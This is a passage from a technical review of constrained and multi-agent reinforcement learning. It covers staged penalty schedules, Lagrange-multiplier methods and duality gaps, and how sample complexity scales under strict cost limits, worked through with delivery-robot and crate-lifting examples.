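The automatic rule switched at very different times on different tasks. At w_c = 1, it switched after about 82,000 steps when balancing a pole, 290,000 when running and 488,000 when swinging up a pendulum. On the harder of two tasks in which a finger turns an object, it switched in only half the runs, after about 1.2 million steps. On three tasks, Freitag and colleagues also tried switching at fixed points, after an eighth, a third and half of the training. The automatic rule performed as well as the fixed switches or better, and usually reached that performance sooner, but even the fixed switches beat using the full reward from the start.

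In the mobile robot test, SAC switched after about 477,000 steps and TD3 after 170,000. SAC kept a higher success rate, and the paper suggests that later switching may be better. However, the two algorithms also differed in their thresholds and in how they explored, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of timing.

The 2026 study by Freitag and colleagues offers better evidence because it varied the switching time within one algorithm. It compared switches after 250,000, 500,000 and one million steps with three automatic rules. Only the earliest switch did noticeably worse, and it still beat using the full reward from the start. It seems that the first stage must last long enough for the agent to learn the task, after which the exact switching time hardly matters. Freitag and colleagues preferred a rule that switches once the task reward has stopped improving and is at least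 1.5 times the reward from random actions. Unlike a fixed reward target, this rule did not have to be set separately for each task.

A rule that adds the constraint only after the agents succeed may never add it. On the fish task, two of the automatic rules never triggered, so the agents never trained on the constraint. This is not visible in the averages, because an agent without constraints can earn a high task reward. With a hard constraint, such a run would produce an agent that had never learned to follow it, so a designer would need to set at least a deadline for the switch.

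How gradually the constraints are added seems to matter less. Freitag and colleagues tried transitions of 0 to 200,000 steps and found similar results, with a slight tendency for longer transitions to do better.

Designers can also tighten the limit gradually instead of raising the penalty weight. They might allow the trained delivery robot six bumps per shift, then four, then two, so that each stage requires only a modest improvement. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, note that this approach reduces the instability caused by large penalties but doesn't determine how large the penalty must be. Threshold methods can also use a "bootstrap constraint", which puts more weight on the task until the agent succeeds often enough.

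### Staging for a team

All the experiments since the smart factory trained a single agent. Ni and colleagues apply a related idea to a team with a shared reward. Their agents have to reach target positions without entering forbidden states, while using as little as possible in total of a resource such as fuel. Reaching the target adds α to the reward, each unit of fuel subtracts m, and a violation subtracts λ and ends the episode. The designer may also add hints that guide the agents towards the target.

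They prove that, in an environment without randomness, the best joint policy is the right one if there are no hints, λ > α and m < α/τ. Here τ is the highest total cost that a team can incur under a joint policy known to obey the constraints. Such a team earns at least α − m·τ, which is above zero, while a team that breaks a constraint earns at most α − λ, which is below zero. Obeying the constraints therefore always earns more than breaking one, and among the policies that obey them, the one with the lowest total cost is best.

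This reward covers the full specification and has the right optimum, but it is hard to learn from. Without hints, the agents earn no positive reward until they reach the target, and the designer doesn't know τ in advance. Ni and colleagues therefore train the team on three problems in turn. The team first learns to reach the target quickly when no states are forbidden, then to do so while avoiding forbidden states, and finally to keep the cost down as well. The second problem provides an estimate of τ. Policies from the simpler problems help with the harder ones, making it easier for the agents to find the optimum that the final reward determines.

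In simulations, the method satisfied the constraints more often than the environment's original rewards or randomly weighted rewards did. These comparisons change the weights as well as the schedule, so they can't show how much the stages contributed.

Other recent experiments teach parts of the task in stages. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning Based Log Loading Automation* (2025), agents that received the whole reward from the start did worse than agents that first learned to grasp and lift a log and then received the reward for unloading it. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) describes a method for robots that carry objects together. The method keeps adjusting the rewards for each stage, because rewards from early stages can otherwise outweigh later ones. Both papers support learning in steps, but neither tests adding a constraint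 later.

It is also harder to choose when to switch with a team. If the penalties start when the average agent has learned the task, they may still discourage a slower agent. If each agent switches separately, some robots will stop for the alarm while others drive on, and those that switched first will have to adapt again when the others switch.

### Two schedules from language-model training

Developers of language models face a similar problem with long answers. The technical report *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes a model that learned by reinforcement learning to solve problems through written reasoning, and whose answers grew longer and longer during training. To limit this, the Kimi Team compared several answers to the same problem and calculated

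λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

A correct answer receives λ as an additional reward, so the shortest possible one gains 0.5 and the longest loses 0.5. A wrong answer gains nothing and can lose up to 0.5.

In preliminary experiments, the team found that this term could slow early training. The formula suggests a reason. If all the answers to a hard problem are wrong, their rewards differ only in the length term, which penalises the longer ones. The model then learns to write less before it learns to solve the problem, much as the delivery robot learns to stand still. The team therefore trained without the length term at first and then applied it at a constant strength. They call this a gradual warm-up, but they describe switching the term on in a single step and give no figures for the effect of the delay.

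The schedule in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) runs the other way. A model called the orchestrator learns to divide a task among several sub-agents that work in parallel. Its reward is

r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf,

where r_perf measures the result, r_parallel rewards the use of sub-agents, and r_finish rewards subtasks that they complete. Without the first term, the orchestrator tends to do everything itself, and without the second it can collect reward by starting sub-agents for no good purpose. Both weights fall to zero during training, so that in the end only the result counts.

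Here the designers remove a temporary aid instead of adding a constraint later. Training also limits the number of steps, counting only the steps of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. The delivery robots' designers could similarly keep every penalty at full weight, add a small reward for moving, and gradually phase that reward out. This would address the same failure while preserving the full specification, so it is a serious alternative to delaying the penalties.

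The evidence for it is limited, though. Only the orchestrator learned, while the sub-agents stayed fixed because training both together makes credit assignment ambiguous and learning unstable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the public material lacks the ablations and other details needed to reproduce the method independently. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a system that trains the main agent and its sub-agents together on the final result, without any reward for working in parallel, so such a reward may not always be necessary.

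### Violations before the penalties start

The most serious objection to staging is that the first-stage reward does nothing to discourage violations, which matters when training happens outside a simulator. A penalty doesn't prevent an untrained robot's first violations, but it soon makes them rarer. Suppose the delivery robot with the full reward stops moving after 100 shifts, by which time it has had at most about 2,000 bumps. If a staged robot trains for 2,000 shifts without the penalty and averages 13 bumps per shift, it has 26,000. The staged robot may become the better worker, but few owners would accept that many collisions in a real building.

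In a simulator these violations do no harm, so the designer can complete both stages there and put only the finished policy into the building. If the robots continue to learn in the building, every term should be at full weight. This plan depends on how closely the simulator resembles the building, and Freitag and colleagues did not test their method on real robots. The designer could also stage only the soft constraints and physically prevent violations of the hard ones from the beginning.

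Even in a simulator, staging has a drawback for rules that apply only rarely. Suppose the fire alarm sounds in one shift out of 500. A robot that trains for 3,000 shifts after the switch will meet about six alarms, which may be too few for it to unlearn the habit of driving on. The designer can make rare events such as alarms more frequent in the second stage, but only the ones somebody has thought of. A robot trained with the full reward from the start would meet as few alarms per shift, but it wouldn't have a habit of driving on to unlearn.

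### An experiment on timing

Finding the best time to switch would require training the same team with the same final reward and varying only when the penalties start. They could start at the first step, after 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of training, or when the team's task performance stops improving. Another group would have all the penalties from the start plus a temporary reward for activity, as in Kimi K2.5. Every group would need the same number of training steps and the same tuning effort, and should reset exploration and the optimiser at the same points.

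The experiment should run once with a hard constraint that conflicts with the task and once with one that doesn't. If early penalties fail because they discourage exploration, teams should do better the later the penalties start, until they have learned the task, after which further delay should make little difference. If the networks lose their ability to adapt, teams should do worse again when the penalties start very late, and replacing the networks with fresh ones at that point should help. The experiment should count the finished tasks and the episodes with at least one violation at the end of training, as well as every violation during training. That total would show how many violations the staged teams commit for each additional task they learn to finish.

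## The case for thresholds instead of penalties

A staged reward changes when the penalties start, but somebody still has to choose their weights. The owner of the delivery robots can probably say that one bump in ten shifts is tolerable, but would have to guess how many deliveries a bump is worth. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets only the tolerable rate of bumps, and the training algorithm works out the penalty weight.

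### Cost totals with their own limits

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in 1999. It has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and reward r, plus one or more cost functions c₁, …, c_m. Each cost function has a threshold dᵢ. A policy π has an expected return and an expected total for each cost:

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ·r(sₜ, aₜ)] and Jᵢ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ·cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)].

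The agent has to maximise J(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i. A policy that meets all the thresholds is called feasible.

Once a cost is below its threshold, the robot gains nothing by reducing it further. If the owner allows one bump in ten shifts, for example, the robot has no incentive to cut this to one in twenty. Under a fixed penalty, each bump it avoids still increases its reward, so it may give up deliveries to be more cautious than the owner requires.

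### The Lagrangian method

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to turn it into a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. With a single constraint, the reward and the excess cost combine into the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Fix a policy and suppose that an opponent picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the threshold, the opponent can push L down without limit by raising λ. If the policy meets the threshold, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves J(π). Choosing the policy with the best outcome against this opponent is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem. Call its value P*.
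2. Now reverse the order and fix λ first. The term λ·d is then a constant, so the best policy is the one that maximises the expected discounted sum of r − λ·c. This is an ordinary reward with λ as the penalty weight, and any standard algorithm can train on it. Call the resulting maximum g(λ).
3. For a feasible policy, J_c(π) − d is zero or negative, so L is at least J(π). It follows that g(λ) is never below P*. The lowest value of g over all λ is called D*, and the duality gap is D* − P*.
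4. For each policy, L is a straight line in λ with slope d − J_c(π). As the maximum of such lines, g is convex, so moving downhill leads to its minimum. This gives the update rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_c(π) − d)),

where η is a step size.

Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the multiplier λ as the penalty for violating the constraint. In practice, an algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating λ, with the policy changing faster, rather than fully training a new policy for each λ.

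### A robot with a power limit

Suppose a robot chooses at every step between working and idling. Working earns 1 and draws 1 unit of power, idling earns and draws nothing, and the average draw must not exceed 0.5. The robot's average reward and average draw both equal the share of time it works, so the best policy earns 0.5 per step by working half the time, for example by tossing a coin at every step. A policy that always takes the same action can't match this, because always working breaks the limit and always idling earns nothing. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but a constrained one may not.

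Using averages per step, the Lagrangian is

L = x − λ·(x − 0.5) = (1 − λ)·x + 0.5·λ.

With a fixed weight below 1, the factor in front of x is positive, so the robot works all the time. With a weight above 1, it always idles. At exactly 1, every value of x is equally good, including 0.5, so no fixed weight makes working half the time the only best policy. Massiani and colleagues' example with a penalty of 10 behaves the same way.

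The maximum over x is g(λ) = 1 − 0.5·λ for weights up to 1 and g(λ) = 0.5·λ for larger ones. Its minimum is 0.5, at λ = 1. The best feasible policy also earns a reward of 0.5, so the duality gap is zero. The multiplier method has found the right weight and value, but the weight alone doesn't determine how often the robot should work.

Updating λ doesn't make the robot choose an intermediate amount of work either. If λ starts at 0 and η is 0.3, the robot works constantly and λ rises by 0.15 per update. After seven updates λ is 1.05, and the best response is to idle. The draw then falls to zero, λ drops back to 0.90, and the robot returns to constant work, after which the cycle repeats. A smaller η makes λ vary less, but a robot that always chooses the best response still switches between working constantly and idling.

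The average of these policies is correct, and some algorithms with proven guarantees return a random mixture of all the policies they went through. If the robot picks one of them each morning and keeps it all day, its expected draw is 0.5, but each day it draws either 1 or 0. A second robot that tosses a coin at every step has the same expected draw and stays close to the limit every day. If the limit protects a battery that recharges overnight, only the second robot is acceptable.

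### Why the gap is zero for one agent

The result holds beyond this example. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove that P* = D* for a single agent if the reward and cost functions are bounded and at least one policy meets every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The policies may randomise.

The result is not obvious, because the return of a policy is a complicated function of its action probabilities, and problems of this kind can have a gap. The proof describes a policy by its occupation measure instead:

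ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ)·Σ γᵗ·P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

A policy's occupation measure gives the discounted share of time that the agent spends in each state s taking each action a. The return and the cost totals are both weighted sums of these shares. Any weighted average of two occupation measures is also the occupation measure of some policy. So if one policy has a return of 10 and a cost of 2, and another has a return of 20 and a cost of 6, averaging their occupation measures equally gives a policy with a return of 15 and a cost of 4.

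The best achievable reward, plotted against the limit, is therefore a concave curve. A straight line can touch this curve from above at any point within its range, and the line's slope is the multiplier. If the curve had a dent, no line could touch it there from above, and the gap would be positive.

Neural networks can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss can be made arbitrarily small if the network can imitate every policy closely enough. If its action probabilities differ from the intended ones by at most ε in total in each state, the occupation measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.2 at γ = 0.95 and 1 at γ = 0.99, while the largest possible difference is 2. For tasks with a long horizon, the network therefore has to be very accurate for the bound to be useful.

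The theorem also doesn't cover complete bans. A ban sets the threshold to zero, and no policy can have a cost below zero, so Slater's condition fails. The gap may still be zero, as it is for the power robot, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. With a threshold of zero, the multiplier can also only rise, because the excess cost is never negative. If exploration keeps causing occasional violations, the multiplier keeps growing for as long as training lasts.

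The theorem can also fail when the constraints must hold in the worst of a range of possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example with a positive duality gap. A policy that blends two others under one set of transition probabilities may not blend them under another, so the argument from occupation measures no longer holds. This matters to a designer who is unsure how well the simulator matches the building. A team whose members randomise independently is another case in which the theorem can fail.

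### 399 searches for the right weights

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis et al., 2022) tested how hard it is to find good penalty weights by trial and error. The agent, a prototype for a video game character, had to reach a goal in a small arena. It also had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

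The researchers tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. Every combination had its own training run of three million steps, followed by 1,000 test episodes.

| Constraints in the reward | Training runs | Runs that obeyed the constraints and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

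With the marker alone, every weight was high enough to satisfy the constraint. The lava interfered with the task much more. Two pairs of marker and lava weights succeeded, 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0, while most other pairs led to violations or poor navigation. The largest search used more than a billion training steps and found no weights that worked.

This is strong evidence that a coarse search becomes impractical as constraints accumulate, but suitable weights may still exist between the seven values. Some combinations may also have had the right optimum but failed because the agent didn't learn it in three million steps, as probably happened to the r5 teams in the smart factory.

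### Five constraints and no progress

Roy and colleagues replaced the weights with thresholds, using costs that are 1 when the agent shows a certain behaviour and 0 otherwise. The average of such an indicator cost is the share of steps with that behaviour, so "at most 1% of the time in lava" becomes a threshold of 0.01. With ordinary discounted totals, the designer would have to convert this figure. At γ = 0.95, the discount factors over an endless run add up to 20, so the threshold would be 0.01 × 20 = 0.2.

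The thresholds are now easy to understand, but they apply to steps rather than episodes. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of touching lava on each step, it touches lava at least once in about 63% of 100-step episodes. A designer who wants lava-free episodes therefore needs a much lower threshold or an indicator for the whole episode.

A second change dealt with constraints that take a long time to learn. Until the agent has learned to obey, the multiplier keeps growing and the updates to the policy become ever larger. In a deliberately extreme test, Roy and colleagues forbade the agent from ever touching the ground, which is impossible, and replaced this with a feasible constraint after 7.5 million steps. By then learning had collapsed. To prevent this, they computed the multipliers from adjustable parameters z_k and a constant a₀:

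λ_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

The multipliers now add up to less than 1, and the remainder, λ₀, is the weight of the task. One constraint can still dominate, but the updates stay bounded. Learning still worked in the same test.

With these two changes, agents learned the task under any one of five constraints. With all five at once, they obeyed every constraint but never learned the task. They had settled into a trivial behaviour from which almost any attempt to reach the goal would have violated a constraint.

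The formula makes this worse, because the task's weight is only about 1% if a₀ is 0 and all five parameters have risen to 3. But the underlying problem is the same as in the smart factory's emergency scenario. The thresholds removed the need to guess the weights, but the agents still learned to satisfy the constraints before they learned to do the task.

Roy and colleagues fixed this by making success a constraint too. They required the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes and gave this requirement its own multiplier, λ_success, which rises along with the others while the agent succeeds too rarely. With this change, the agents learned the task and satisfied all five constraints.

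Learning was much faster when the success multiplier also strengthened the ordinary task reward, which guides the agent towards the goal at every step. In this version, called a bootstrap constraint, the task reward has the weight

max(λ₀, λ_success).

Once the agent succeeds often enough, λ_success can fall, and λ₀ takes over again. In effect, the algorithm creates its own staged schedule, which has the same drawback that the agent violates constraints early in training. In a larger world with uneven terrain and buildings, the method also solved the task and satisfied four constraints, but took up to 50 million steps.

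The success threshold also affects the final balance between reaching the goal and avoiding lava. If the agent can't reach the goal in 99% of episodes without touching lava, no policy can meet both a 99% success threshold and a strict lava rule. With a hard constraint on lava, it would be safer to set a modest success threshold, just high enough to get the agent started.

Comparing the 343 failed searches with the final success on five constraints isn't a fair test of thresholds against penalties. The agents with five constraints trained for ten million steps instead of three million and had extra help with the task. Roy and colleagues didn't give agents with fixed penalties the same help. A useful control would be to take the multipliers from the end of a successful run and train a new agent with them as fixed weights.

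### A general argument for constraints

In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They give three reasons.

The first argument is that a penalised problem may have no weight that leads to the right solution. In their example, the task is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit. With a penalty weight below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit, and with a weight above 1 it is at 0, which is needlessly cautious. The correct answer is not a minimum at any weight. The power robot's problem is similar, but the robot can randomise, so working half the time is at least among the best policies at a weight of 1. The argument is therefore weaker for a single learning agent, where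 the zero-gap theorem rules out cases like the cosine example.

The second reason is that penalties take more tuning. In one experiment, a classifier had to give class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. The researchers tried 20 penalty weights, then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier. Fifteen of the step sizes came within a percentage point of the target, but none of the penalty weights did. The multiplier method was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search of penalty weights between 1 and 2.15 might have succeeded. The multiplier method also made each run only about 5% longer.

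The tuning argument is weaker for a total ban, because Massiani and colleagues proved that any sufficiently large penalty is enough, at least in theory.

The third reason is accountability. Raising the permitted number of collisions visibly changes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight can pass as routine tuning even if it makes the system less safe. An inspector can also check whether the system meets a stated threshold. This may be the strongest of the three arguments because it doesn't depend on which algorithm learns better. It also doesn't require the Lagrangian method, since a designer can publish a threshold, train with fixed penalties and then test whether the agent meets it.

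Ramirez and colleagues grant several points to the other side:

- Penalties suit preferences that have no natural threshold.
- They are simpler to use, because they fit into ordinary training programs without extra variables.
- They often give acceptable results after moderate tuning.
- Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, especially when the program estimates violations from small samples.
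- A system that meets its constraints on the training data may break them on new data.

They reply that penalties have the last problem too, and that the difficulty of constrained training is a reason to improve the methods. But their own cosine example shows how much the method matters, because the plain multiplier update doesn't converge on it and they found the right answer only with a damped version.

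### Multipliers that overshoot

Damping has a longer history in reinforcement learning. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traced many violations during training to oscillating multipliers. The plain update adds up all past excess costs, so after a long period of violations the multiplier is high and takes time to come down, even if the agent has already become too cautious. As a remedy, Stooke and colleagues borrowed the PID controller from control engineering. It sets the multiplier from the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and the latest change in cost. If the cost is rising quickly, the penalty can increase before much excess has accumulated.

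This improved results on their benchmark, but a later comparison found that no update rule was best in every case. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained 2,480 agents on eight simulated tasks. They tried 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, then compared the best one for each limit with plain and PID updates. The table gives the average cost at the end of training for four navigation tasks, over ten runs each.

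| Task | Cost limit | Best fixed weight | Plain update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 3.91 | 9.61 | 4.10 |
| Circle | 25 | 4.75 | 19.94 | 23.37 |
| Goal | 10 | 8.49 | 9.06 | 27.47 |
| Goal | 25 | 25.48 | 25.52 | 30.84 |
| Button | 10 | 11.39 | 7.78 | 15.56 |
| Button | 25 | 14.11 | 26.73 | 24.85 |
| Push | 10 | 11.88 | 8.88 | 10.68 |
| Push | 25 | 28.05 | 25.35 | 20.36 |

The plain update met the strict limit on all four tasks, while PID met it on only one. PID met the looser limit on three tasks and the plain update on one, though the plain update's misses were small. PID's worst result was on the Goal task, where the average cost was almost three times the limit. These results partly reflect the settings, because Spoor and colleagues gave the PID rule very small coefficients and switched off the term that responds to the latest change. Better settings might have helped,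 but the designer would have to go back to tuning to find them.

Choosing a threshold also requires some knowledge of the task. On the Goal task, agents with the plain update earned 22.83 at a limit of 25 but only 6.62 at a limit of 10. An owner who picks the lower limit because it sounds safer may not realise that the agents will lose most of their performance. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing several limits for this reason.

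*Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, similarly warns that a high starting value or learning rate for the multiplier can lead to low reward, while low values can lead to violations. The classifier's tolerance for 15 of 20 step sizes therefore doesn't seem to carry over to reinforcement learning in general.

Newer methods are designed to make the multiplier respond more smoothly. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The plain and PID updates are special cases of this controller. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) address the jump in the power example. If the policy stays fixed, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian is zero below the limit and as large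 as allowed above it. They replace this jump with a gradual rise that can begin before the agent reaches the limit. For instance, if every run has the same cost, the penalty starts when that cost reaches half the limit.

In tests on HASARD, a set of tasks that agents learn from camera images, the method earned more reward than the human baseline in six of 18 settings while staying within the limit on average cost. But an early penalty can make the agent too cautious. The proof that the method reaches the true optimum requires a parameter whose correct value depends on the optimal multiplier, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

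### The extra samples for strict compliance

Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with the update rule. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculated how many samples an agent needs from a simulator that can start from any state and action. S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and ε the permitted loss of reward. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may also exceed the cost limit by ε. Under strict feasibility, its expected cost must stay within the limit. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are:

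| Requirement | Samples |
|---|---|
| No constraint | S·A / [(1 − γ)³·ε²] |
| Relaxed feasibility | S·A / [(1 − γ)³·ε²] |
| Strict feasibility | S·A / [(1 − γ)⁵·ε²·ζ²] |

If a small overshoot of the limit is allowed, the constrained problem is no harder than the unconstrained one. But requiring the policy to stay strictly within the limit multiplies the number of samples needed by 1/[(1 − γ)²·ζ²], where the Slater constant ζ measures how far below the limit the most cautious policy can stay. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this factor in the hardest cases.

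The factor comes from the safety margin. An agent that has only estimated its environment must aim below the limit by a margin Δ, in case its estimates are wrong. It can create this margin by blending its policy with the most cautious one, giving the cautious policy a share of about Δ/ζ. Total rewards lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the blend can reduce the reward by up to Δ/[ζ·(1 − γ)]. To keep this loss below ε, the margin must be no larger than ε·ζ·(1 − γ). The estimates must therefore be accurate to within this margin instead of ε, and the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error.

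For the power robot, idling stays 0.5 below the limit at every step, so (1 − γ)·ζ is 0.5 and the factor is 4. The factor would be 400 with a limit of 0.05 and 10,000 with a limit of 0.01. At a limit of zero, the formula gives no finite number. These are guarantees for the hardest problems of a given size, and a particular problem can be much easier. For example, anyone who knows that idling draws no power can satisfy even a limit of zero without any samples.

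The same pattern holds for an agent that learns from its own episodes and can't choose where to start. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) finds that relaxed feasibility requires no more samples than an unconstrained problem, while strict feasibility multiplies that number by H²/ζ² for episodes of H steps. For limits on long-run averages, such as the robot's power draw, the bound in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also grows with 1/ζ².

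Even strict feasibility limits only the expected cost of the final policy, so policies the agent tries during training may still exceed the limit. All these bounds also grow with the number of actions. For a central controller of several robots, this is the number of joint actions.

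## Whether fixed penalty weights can work for a team

With a single agent, the multiplier method computes the best value that any policy can reach within the limits. The same holds for a central controller that chooses the joint action, since it counts as a single agent. But the delivery robots have no central controller once training ends. Each robot follows its own policy, and any random choices it makes are independent of the other robots' choices. It is not obvious that any penalty weights, whether a designer picks them or an algorithm learns them, will lead such a team to the best behaviour within its limits.

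### Limits on joint behaviour

A constrained Markov game adds cost functions and thresholds to a Markov game. Each cost cₖ(s, a) depends on the state s and the joint action a, and the expected total cost Jₖ(π) under the joint policy π must not exceed the threshold dₖ. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) calls such constraints coupled. For example, whether one car's move at a road junction causes a collision depends on what the other cars do.

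A product policy is a joint policy in which each agent randomises independently:

π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s)·π₂(a₂ | s)·…·π_N(a_N | s).

Agents that see the whole state but share no source of randomness can follow only product policies, in which each agent chooses its action independently given the state. Every deterministic joint policy is a product policy, so this restriction matters only if the best policy that satisfies the constraints is stochastic.

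### Two robots and a heavy crate

Suppose two robots have to lift crates that are too heavy for one. In each step, the team earns a reward of 1 and draws 1 unit of power if both lift. If only one lifts, the team draws 1 unit and earns nothing. If neither lifts, it earns and draws nothing. The average draw must not exceed 0.5 units per step.

Robot 1 lifts with probability p and robot 2 with probability q, so the average reward is pq. The team saves power only when both rest, so its average draw is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If it uses its whole allowance, (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.5, and the reward is

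pq = 1 − (1 − p) − (1 − q) + 0.5.

The team's expected reward per step is highest when the two resting probabilities have the smallest possible sum, which happens when they are equal. Each robot then rests with probability √0.5 ≈ 0.707 and lifts with probability 0.293, so the team earns only 0.293² ≈ 0.086 per step.

With a shared coin, both robots could lift on heads and rest on tails. They would earn 0.5 and draw 0.5, because neither robot would ever lift alone.

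The Lagrangian for the independent robots is

L = pq − λ·(p + q − pq − 0.5).

For any fixed q, this is a straight line in p, so robot 1 can do at least as well by setting p to 0 or 1. The same holds for robot 2 and q, which leaves four cases. L is 1 − 0.5λ if both robots always lift, 0.5λ if neither does, and −0.5λ if only one does. The larger of the first two values is lowest at λ = 1, where both are 0.5. The multiplier method therefore computes 0.5, but the robots can reach only 0.086. The duality gap is about 0.414.

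With a fixed weight below 1, the best policy is to lift all the time, and with a weight above 1 it is never to lift. The single power robot behaved the same way, but at a weight of exactly 1 it could work half the time without lowering its penalised reward. For the two robots at that weight, always lifting and never lifting both have a penalised reward of 0, while the team's best policy within the limit, lifting independently with probability 0.293, has 0.086 − 0.5 = −0.414. No fixed weight makes that policy optimal, or even tied for optimal.

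A weight of about 0.414 does make that policy a Nash equilibrium. If robot 2 lifts with probability 0.293, robot 1's choice makes no difference to the penalised reward. But this equilibrium is unstable. If both robots lift slightly more often, each gains by lifting even more often, until both always lift.

The gap also depends on the power limit:

| Limit on average draw | Best reward with independent robots | Value from the multiplier method |
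|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.468 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a shared coin of the right bias, the robots can earn every reward in the last column, and these rewards lie on a straight line. The independent robots' rewards dip below that line, which cannot happen with a single agent. Independent robots can do even worse in larger teams. If three robots must all lift at once, the best independent policy at a limit of 0.5 earns about 0.009, while robots with a shared coin still earn 0.5.

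### What separate coins cost

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that cooperative teams can have a positive duality gap. The single-agent proof relies on averaging occupation measures, and this step fails for product policies. Averaging "always lift" and "never lift" gives a joint policy in which both robots lift half the time and neither lifts the other half. But two robots that randomise independently must satisfy

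P(both lift)·P(neither lifts) = P(only robot 1 lifts)·P(only robot 2 lifts).

For the averaged policy, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0, so it isn't a product policy.

The general version of this condition is a set of quadratic equations covering every state and joint action. For a single agent, these equations disappear and the constrained problem becomes a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. For a team without constraints, some deterministic joint policy is optimal, and standard methods find it. Chen and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm for a team with constraints.

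They also show that the gap is positive exactly when none of a central controller's best policies under the constraints is a product policy, in which each agent chooses its actions independently. The gap is the reward that the team loses because its members can't randomise together. For any fixed weight, the best joint policy needs no randomness, so independent agents that see the whole state can do as well as a central controller. The multiplier method therefore computes what a controller could achieve under the constraints.

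The gap is less of a problem than the crate example suggests. By a standard property of linear programs, a controller with one cost limit has an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state, between two joint actions. If those actions differ only in what robot 1 does, robot 1 can randomise alone and there is no gap. The crate example is a bad case because both robots have to switch at once and the environment has only that one state.

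### Two algorithms that can each fail

Chen and colleagues compare the multiplier method with a "primal" algorithm that has no multipliers. At each iteration, the algorithm checks the constraints in random order and stops at the first one whose estimated total misses its threshold by more than a set tolerance. Every agent then adjusts its policy to improve that total. If there is no such constraint, the agents adjust their policies to improve the reward. This avoids the duality gap, but the algorithm's error bound has a different extra term, which disappears only when the value of a joint action splits into separate contributions from the agents.

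In their first example, two agents choose between options A and B and earn 1 if they match. They must also match on A at least a sixteenth of the time, and likewise on B. The multiplier method switched between "always A" and "always B", each of which breaks one of the constraints. The primal algorithm came close to the best product policy from all five starting points the researchers tried, and met both constraints after about 2,500 iterations.

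In the second example, only matching on A earns a reward, and the agents must match, on either option, at least 90% of the time. The multiplier method finds "always A" immediately. The primal algorithm never satisfies the constraint if the agents' starting probabilities of choosing A add up to exactly 1, such as 0.7 and 0.3. Each agent moves towards the other's preference until both choose A with probability 0.5, so they match only half the time.

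These examples prove that neither algorithm is always better. The failure in the second example depends on an exact coincidence in the starting policies, which a little noise in training would probably disrupt. The multiplier method's failure in the first example is more worrying because it doesn't require such a coincidence.

### Agents with separate rewards

Alatur and colleagues find the same problem in a wider class of games. In a Markov potential game, agents may have different rewards, but they share a single function of the joint policy, called the potential. Whenever one agent changes its policy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's return. A team with a shared reward is a special case, where the potential is the team's return.

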